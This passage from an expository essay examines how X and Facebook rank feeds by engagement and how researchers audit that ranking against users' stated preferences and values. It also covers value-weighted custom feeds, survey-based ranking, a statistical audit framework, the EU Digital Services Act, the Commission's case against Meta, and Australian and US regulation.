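Even the evidence about replies is thin. The extension recorded 961 usable reactions from 149 people, so if 6.8% of those were replies, there were only about 65. Chance could strongly affect results that divide 65 replies between two parties and relate them to 19 values. Both correlations for replies are close to zero. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) claims that people are more inclined to react to posts they disagree with than to posts they agree with. That goes well beyond the paper's results, since likes and reposts were far more common than replies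 and fitted people's values.

The pattern could also come from what is popular on X. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies across the platform fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A ranker that favours popular posts would therefore suit Republicans better, even without any replies from Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts in the ranked feed had far more likes than those in the chronological one, which also fits this explanation. Both causes may contribute.

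An experiment could separate these explanations by asking a randomly chosen group of Democrats not to reply to posts they disagree with for a few weeks. If X then promoted fewer such posts to them than to other Democrats, their own replies must have been part of the cause. If there was no difference between the groups, the popularity explanation would be more plausible.

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has provided some support for the explanation based on replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", and that X knew angry replies led to people seeing more of it. His statement is about everyone on X, so it doesn't explain the difference between the parties. But he would have known how the ranker behaved, and he had little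 reason to invent an unflattering fact about it.

Bier also said that X had fixed the problem in July 2026 by giving the reply predictor "a 15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data. The change resembles a bonus in the August code, which adds 15 to a reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other. If he meant that bonus, it made the weight four times as large, not fifteen. It could still help by moving friends' posts above strangers' arguments. But replies to strangers still count for far more than likes, so the incentive remains when no friend has posted anything that Joan would answer.

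### Posts and values are different standards

The two audits can disagree about the same post. Milli and colleagues asked people whether they wanted posts like the one in front of them. Epstein and colleagues asked what people cared about in general, then checked whether the posts expressed it. A post can fit someone's values but be too boring for her to want it, and she can also want a post that goes against her values. Joan might value tolerance but follow an intolerant politician because she wants to know what he is proposing. Some people want to see misinformation so that they can discuss it with relatives who believe it.

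The results suggest that the two standards differ. In the 2023 audit, users rated the ranked timeline slightly higher overall. Their ratings should have been lower if amplifying posts that clash with people's values usually meant showing them posts they didn't want. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the audits covered different years and somewhat different posts. Asking the same people both kinds of question about the same posts would give a better answer.

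The question about posts is a better measure of divergence, because people answered it after reading the post and said directly whether they wanted to see it. Their answers are still quick judgements, and people may say "No" to a quarrel that they enjoy. Answers to the question about values depend less on the mood of the moment, but getting from "I care about equality" to "I want this post" requires a much longer inference.

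Labelling adds another source of error to the study of values. In related work, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the labeller and compared its labels with human ratings of 4,562 posts. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 on average, while one person's ratings differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model therefore did slightly better than a typical person, but people don't agree closely on what a post expresses.

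Random labelling mistakes would tend to hide a relation between values and amplification, but a consistent mistake could create one. For example, a model might label every furious post about crime as an expression of concern for a safe society. If X promotes those posts because they are furious, the ranker will seem to favour conservation values. Milli and colleagues had less of this problem because the readers themselves judged the posts. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge the posts' emotions and politics, and got similar results.

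Neither sample represents all users of X. Participants had to install an extension that copied their feed, and the extensions didn't record feeds on phones. The 2023 participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a large 2020 election survey: 56% called themselves Democrats, compared with 43% in the survey. The quotas in the 2024 study corrected its balance of parties, but they can't correct for any difference between Democrats who will install such an extension and those who won't.

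X has also rewritten its recommender since the researchers collected their data. The audits are good evidence that an engagement-based ranker on X promoted angrier political posts than users wanted and, for Democrats, posts that fitted their values less well. They can't show whether the current recommender does the same, but researchers could repeat both audits without X's help.

### Letting users rank by their own values

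In the same paper, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could give a feed its values directly. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 values, and the listener gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The score of post $i$ is then

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{v=1}^{19} w_v\, x_{iv},$$

where $w_v$ is the listener's weight for value $v$ and $x_{iv}$ is how strongly the post expresses it.

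Suppose Joan gives caring a weight of 1, independent thought 0.5 and power −1. A post about neighbours raising money for a sick child scores 6 on caring, for a total of 6. A long explanation of a tax proposal scores 5 on independent thought, for a total of 2.5. A clip of politicians shouting scores 5 on power and 1 on independent thought, for a total of −4.5, so it ranks last. X uses the same kind of weighted sum, but here Joan sets the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses rather than to what she will do with it.

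In the first experiment, 141 American users of X completed a 57-question survey about their values. The researchers took posts from each person's own For You feed and ranked them by one value the person considered important. They showed each person the top twenty beside the top twenty in X's order, without labels, and asked which feed contained more of that value. People chose correctly 76.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 90% for caring but only 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

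In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. They then tried to identify which feed of fresh posts followed their settings. Those who had changed one value succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more than one. Moving even more sliders didn't reduce the success rate much further. A control with many settings may therefore give people more choice but make it harder for them to check whether it works.

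The resulting feeds had almost no relation to X's order. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 feeds from the 47 people who could use every slider with X's order, and found an average Kendall's tau of 0.06. Tau is the share of pairs of posts that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so if there are no ties, 0.06 means that they agreed on about 53% of pairs. The researchers conclude that current rankers don't reflect the values people want to see. That may be right, but a random shuffle would also have a tau of about zero, so the figure doesn't show that the new feeds are better. All the posts also came from For You, so X's ranker had already selected them.

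The slider settings people chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with the values they reported in the survey. People's general values therefore give some indication of the feed they would ask for, but leave most of it unexplained. This is a good reason not to treat the negative correlations in the 2024 audit as a measure of how much unwanted content X showed.

Part of the difficulty may be that 19 broad values leave out much of what people look for in a feed. They don't really cover Joan's wish for long explanations, or a wish for jokes. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built an extension that reorders X as people read it, using any of 78 values drawn from six lists. In an experiment with 257 people, those with access to all 78 values could describe what they wanted more precisely than those who had only one of the lists.

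The experiments by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues show that a feed can follow a listener's instructions well enough for her to recognise the result. They don't show that she would like it, because the main test asked people to identify their feed, not which one they preferred. Joan might give caring the highest weight and recognise the resulting feed immediately, but still close it after ten minutes. Each person also used the system in only one session.

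Such feeds also risk echoing what people already believe. On the researchers' measure, the feeds people built gained much more content about caring, equality and similar values than about power and wealth, but a post can express a value that a reader holds and still attack people the reader dislikes. For example, a demand for equality may include an insult to everyone who voted the other way. The scoring formula rewards the value and has no term for the insult. The simulated Twitter timeline had the same weakness, since it kept hostility towards the reader's opponents.

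Epstein told 404 Media that feeds full of agreeable values would be "a very scary and dark reality", though he guesses that many people would ask for some variety if they stopped to think. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest looking for posts that express opposing values but that people on both sides appreciate. They also suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level across the population. Such a limit would stop someone from removing every post about tolerance, but it would also stop Joan from filling her feed with harmless posts about nature. Setting a minimum for only a few values would restrict Joan less, but someone else would have to choose those values.

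## Audits with inside access and the laws behind them

The researchers who audited X from outside couldn't see most of the posts that X scored but didn't show, and they couldn't change how it ranked them. X's staff can do both. A company can randomly assign millions of people to different rankers, keep some of them on an old ranker for years, join survey answers to its logs, and look up the weights and training targets. Outsiders get this evidence only if the company gives them access, a regulator obtains it, or somebody leaks it.

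*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed public account of such tests. It combines published studies, leaked Facebook documents and material from a one-day workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. Readers can't check the workshop material, which often concerns unnamed companies, and some of the authors work for platforms.

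### Why short tests favour engagement

Before launching a ranking change, a company typically tests it for one or two weeks. Clicks and viewing time respond within days, but people who are tiring of a feed may take months to leave. Suppose a new ranker immediately raises viewing by 10% per person, while the share of users who leave each month stays at 1% for two months and then rises to 2%.

| Time since the change | Total viewing compared with the old ranker |
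|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +10% |
| 6 months | +5.6% |
| 12 months | −0.6% |
| 24 months | −12% |

A two-week test would show only the gain. An analyst measuring viewing per remaining user would see a 10% gain even after two years, because the average no longer includes the people who left.

To catch late effects, some companies keep a *holdout group*, whose members go without new features for six months or more. One Facebook holdout group had fewer of the ranking terms that push down poor-quality posts, such as clickbait. After a month, its members were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. YouTube found something similar when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time had fallen 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen relative to a holdout group. In both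 cases, a decision based on early activity would have favoured the feed that people later used less.

Longer tests sometimes show that engagement ranking increases use by more than a short test would suggest. In one experiment with a roughly chronological feed, Facebook users spent 3% less time on the site after ten days, and their time on it was still falling when the test ended. In another, in 2020, the loss averaged 20% over three months.

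A holdout group also measures only how much people use the app. Joan may stay on an app because her friends do, whatever she thinks of the feed. The comparison misses changes in what speakers produce, because speakers write for the ranker that most people have, and the holdout group sees that work too.

### Ranking by survey answers

Surveys about individual posts come closer to measuring informed preference, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them. A company asks a random sample of people a question such as whether a post was worth their time. It then trains a model to predict everyone else's answers and adds the prediction to the weighted sum. Random sampling helps because a small share of users supplies most of the engagement data.

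One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. This is weak, but it can still help a system that has many posts to choose from. If predictions and answers follow a bell curve and the system picks the 10 posts with the highest predictions from a pool of 500, those predictions average 2.42 standard deviations above the mean. The answers should then average $0.2 \times 2.42 = 0.48$ standard deviations above the pool's average. This assumes the model works as well on the whole pool as on the surveyed posts, which may not be true. Several platforms said the same model performed differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics.

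The wording of the question matters too. Participants said that people rarely answer below four on a five-point scale, which may explain why YouTube has offered choices running from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question because the answers suit it. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

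In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" question, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In a later test, it used clicks on the small cross that hides a post to predict which posts people would dislike. This raised the "worth your time" measure by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%, even though people use negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

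The evidence that ranking by survey answers keeps people on a platform is weaker than the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues suggests. They write there that asking users what they want to see can increase retention. But in the body of the paper they report only that several platforms found at least one survey model that correlated with retention, that other models didn't correlate with it, and that no clear public evidence exists. The later disclosures from Netflix and X, described above, add little evidence.

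Answers to general questions about satisfaction or well-being are much less sensitive to ranking. Its effects on well-being and polarisation are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a company needs about 6,300 people in each group. To detect an effect of 0.01, it needs about 157,000. A small average effect can also hide a larger effect on a minority of people. If a change harms one person in ten by 0.1 standard deviations and doesn't affect the rest, the average moves by only 0.01.

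Auditors with inside access can also see the posts that the system rejected, and without those they can misjudge the posts it showed. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated, so that a quarter of posts are high on both, a quarter only on engagement, a quarter only on quality, and a quarter on neither. If the ranker drops only the posts that are low on both, every unengaging post it shows is of high quality, but only half the engaging ones are. An outsider would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be worse. Workshop participants did believe that engagement and quality are often negatively related, but they had evidence beyond the displayed posts.

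An auditor who can read the weights and training targets can also check whether a survey prediction meaningfully affects the ranking. With the company's estimates of satisfaction, the auditor can calculate the loyalty gap.

### The user-driven audit

A regulator could test a ranker without reading its code or collecting anyone's data. In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023) propose a five-step audit that compares the feed a platform gives a user with a feed made only from content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from friends and followed accounts. The platform may still add advertisements and suggested posts, but the two feeds must be similar enough that a person would make similar decisions after reading either one.

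1. The auditor picks a set of test users, who can be invented, and has the platform run its ranker on their details.
2. For each test user, the platform returns a ranked feed and a baseline feed of the same length. By default, the baseline is a random draw from the posts that the user has agreed to see.
3. The auditor shuffles the two feeds so as not to know which is which.
4. The auditor describes each post in numbers and, for each feed, estimates the probability distribution that its posts came from.
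5. The auditor tests whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. If they do for even one test user, the platform fails.

To see how the test works, suppose that the only number is a post's position on a left–right scale, and that positions follow a bell curve. Let $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F^2$ be the mean and variance in the ranked feed, and $\mu_B$ and $\sigma_B^2$ those in the baseline. The auditor calculates

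$$D(s) = \frac{(\mu_F-\mu_B)^2}{s} + \frac{(\sigma_F^2-\sigma_B^2)^2}{2s^2}$$

twice, once with $s=\sigma_F^2$ and once with $s=\sigma_B^2$. The platform fails if either result exceeds $\frac{2}{m}\chi^2_2(1-\alpha)$, where $m$ is the number of posts in each feed, $\alpha$ is the accepted rate of false alarms, and $\chi^2_2(1-\alpha)$ is a value from a standard statistical table. With 30 posts and $\alpha = 0.01$, the limit is 0.614.

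Suppose the baseline has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A ranked feed with the same variance gives 0.25 and passes if its mean is 0.5, but gives 1.0 and fails if its mean is 1. The auditor doesn't ask users what they decided. The reasoning is that if the auditor can't statistically tell the ranked feed from the baseline, nobody could confidently tell apart the decisions people would make after reading each.

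Cen and colleagues argue that under certain conditions the audit doesn't reduce a platform's revenue, because the platform can make its feed pass by adding variety that doesn't affect revenue. But their proof adds the same variety to both of the feeds it compares, and a platform doesn't control a baseline that depends on whom the user follows. In the example, extra variety can't make the feed with a mean of 1 pass, because when $s$ is the baseline's variance of 1, the formula gives at least 1.0 however varied the ranked feed is.

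The verdict also depends on settings that have little to do with the ranker. With feeds of ten posts instead of 30, the limit rises to 1.84, so the feed with a mean of 1 passes. With 100 test users, the strictest $\alpha$ the paper allows is 0.01. At that setting, a platform that gave everyone a random draw from their own baseline would still fail roughly 63% of the time, because one false alarm in 100 tests is enough to fail the audit. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) similarly argues that the earlier audits on which this one builds may raise too many false alarms, because they protect a hypothetical "most gullible" user whom slight changes in a feed could sway.

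The audit needs little access, because the platform only has to run its ranker and the baseline program on the auditor's inputs and return the results. But it measures how far a platform moves people away from their existing choices, not whether those choices serve them, so it misses most of what divergence from her interests would mean for Joan. If she follows mostly politicians who shout, a feed full of shouting would pass, while one that brought her many concerts by unknown bands might fail, even if she would choose the concerts with full information. Cen and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, that someone who enjoys conspiracy theories will have them in the baseline. The test also ignores the order of the posts, and an earlier version of the ranker may have influenced whom she follows.

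### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators and some researchers a legal way to obtain evidence from inside platforms. The table is based on the text published by the Council of the EU. Article 27 covers online platforms generally, and the other articles in the table cover only very large ones, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

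| Article | What the platform must do | What this offers an audit of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain in its terms the most significant ranking criteria and why they matter | A list of criteria, with no evidence that they serve listeners |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including those from its recommender | Evidence on listed harms, such as those to rights, elections and health |
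| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against those risks | Possible changes to the recommender |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit every year | A check on compliance with the Act |
| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user | An alternative feed, which can be of any quality |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | The records needed to measure divergence, if they exist |

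None of these articles requires a platform to find out what its listeners would choose if they were informed. The Act comes closest in Article 25, which forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate people or impair their ability to make "free and informed decisions". That rule covers interface design, such as how prominently each choice appears, and sets no standard for what a recommender should select.

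Disclosure under Article 27 can also be fairly general. The law firm Freshfields reads it as not requiring platforms to list every parameter. A platform that offers several ranking options must let people switch between them at any time, directly from the feed. The EDPB (2025), the board of EU data-protection authorities, says platforms should present the options equally and shouldn't nudge people towards the one based on profiling. But showing everyone the same list of the most popular items would satisfy Article 38, and in the Spotify model described earlier, listeners did worse with popular songs than with random ones.

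In the yearly audits, auditors have the legal power to demand relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff. They can't have sold the company other related services in the past year, audit it for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. The company must publish their report within three months of receiving it, though it may remove confidential material. These rules help the audits establish whether a company has met its obligations. But none of those obligations is to measure divergence, so a company could receive a "positive" opinion without asking a single listener about a post.

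Researchers who want internal data under Article 40 must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results free of charge. A national regulator decides whether they qualify and sends the request to the platform. The research must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, or assess what platforms do about them. A study of whether people regret watching videos late at night could qualify as research on mental well-being. Researchers would find it harder to justify a study of whether Joan would rather have a concert than political clips, although the listed risks include harm to freedom of information and consumer protection. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request for data it doesn't have, such as survey answers if it has never surveyed its users.

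In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers the access to public data that the Act requires.

### The preliminary finding against Meta

The Commission obtained much more in its investigation of Instagram and Facebook, which it opened in May 2024. It examined Meta's risk assessments, internal data and documents, questioned the company, reviewed research and interviewed experts. On 10 July 2026, it announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached the Act through addictive design. The case concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

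The Commission thinks Meta didn't adequately assess how these features could encourage compulsive use and disregarded information about how long minors spend on the apps at night. It also found that people can easily dismiss the tools for limiting their time. Its description of features that put the brain on "autopilot" resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' account of the impulsive self. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented".

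A Meta spokesperson disagreed with the findings, arguing in a statement reported in Il Sole 24 Ore's *Meta* that they take too little account of what the company has done to protect teenagers. Meta can inspect the Commission's files and reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and suggests the announcement is better understood as strategic and symbolic. The Commission reached a similar preliminary view on TikTok in February, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and it is still investigating whether Meta's recommenders draw minors into "rabbit holes".

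This is the closest the Act has come to addressing Joan's problem, since a feed that exploits impulse will often differ from the one she would choose. But the announcement doesn't include a replacement for engagement or a way to check that the new ranking is better. Meta could reduce the weight on viewing time and still show people posts they regret. A convincing check would randomly assign people to the old and new rankers for at least several months, record how long they stay, and ask them about individual posts.

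### Australia's proposal

People in the EU can already opt out of personalised recommendations, according to the Australian magazine Information Age. *Australia targets big tech with algorithm opt-out bill* (Reynoso, 2026) describes a draft Australian law, released on 8 September, that would require social media platforms to let people opt out of content recommended by an algorithm. Platforms would also have to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out of algorithms* (2026). Companies that broke the wider law, called the Digital Duty of Care, could face fines of up to A$109.2 million. The government opened the draft for consultation and planned to introduce a bill later in the year, according to exchange4media's *Australia unveils draft law to let users switch off social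 media algorithms*.

The notice could matter more than the option. Cunningham and colleagues report that only between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of its ranked feed. They also quote an internal Meta document on a setting that hides the number of likes, which 0.72% of people used when they had to turn it on and 35% kept when it was on by default. Because the default has such a strong effect, neither figure is strong evidence of what people would choose after thinking about it. Responses to a notice that everyone had to answer, with neither feed selected in advance, would be better evidence. If people could dismiss the notice, the result would again depend on the default.

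Even a well-designed notice only lets people choose between whole feeds. The Twitter users in Milli and colleagues' audit slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but preferred the political posts in the chronological feed, and users can't express both preferences with a single switch.

### The position in the United States

American law makes such rules harder to write. In 2023, Cen and colleagues listed three obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from being treated as the publishers of other people's posts, the First Amendment limits government interference with speech, and trade secret law lets companies keep their ranking algorithms secret from researchers and lawmakers.

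They designed their audit to avoid all three, because it leaves the code secret and doesn't define any content as bad. The First Amendment part of that claim looks weaker since *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024, when a majority of the Supreme Court treated a platform's ordering of posts as its own expression. A law that kept ranked feeds close to a baseline would restrict that ordering. The majority left open how it would treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no content standards of the platform's own. A feed ranked purely by predicted engagement might fit that description, but most platforms also rank by quality. A company that adds quality scores for its listeners' benefit may therefore strengthen its claim to constitutional protection.

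Much of the inside evidence about American platforms has come from leaks and lawsuits instead of audits. Cunningham and colleagues rely heavily on leaked Facebook documents, and the figures on hidden like counts became public through Massachusetts's lawsuit against Meta. These documents show what the company had measured and when, but outsiders can't rerun the tests or see results that remain private.
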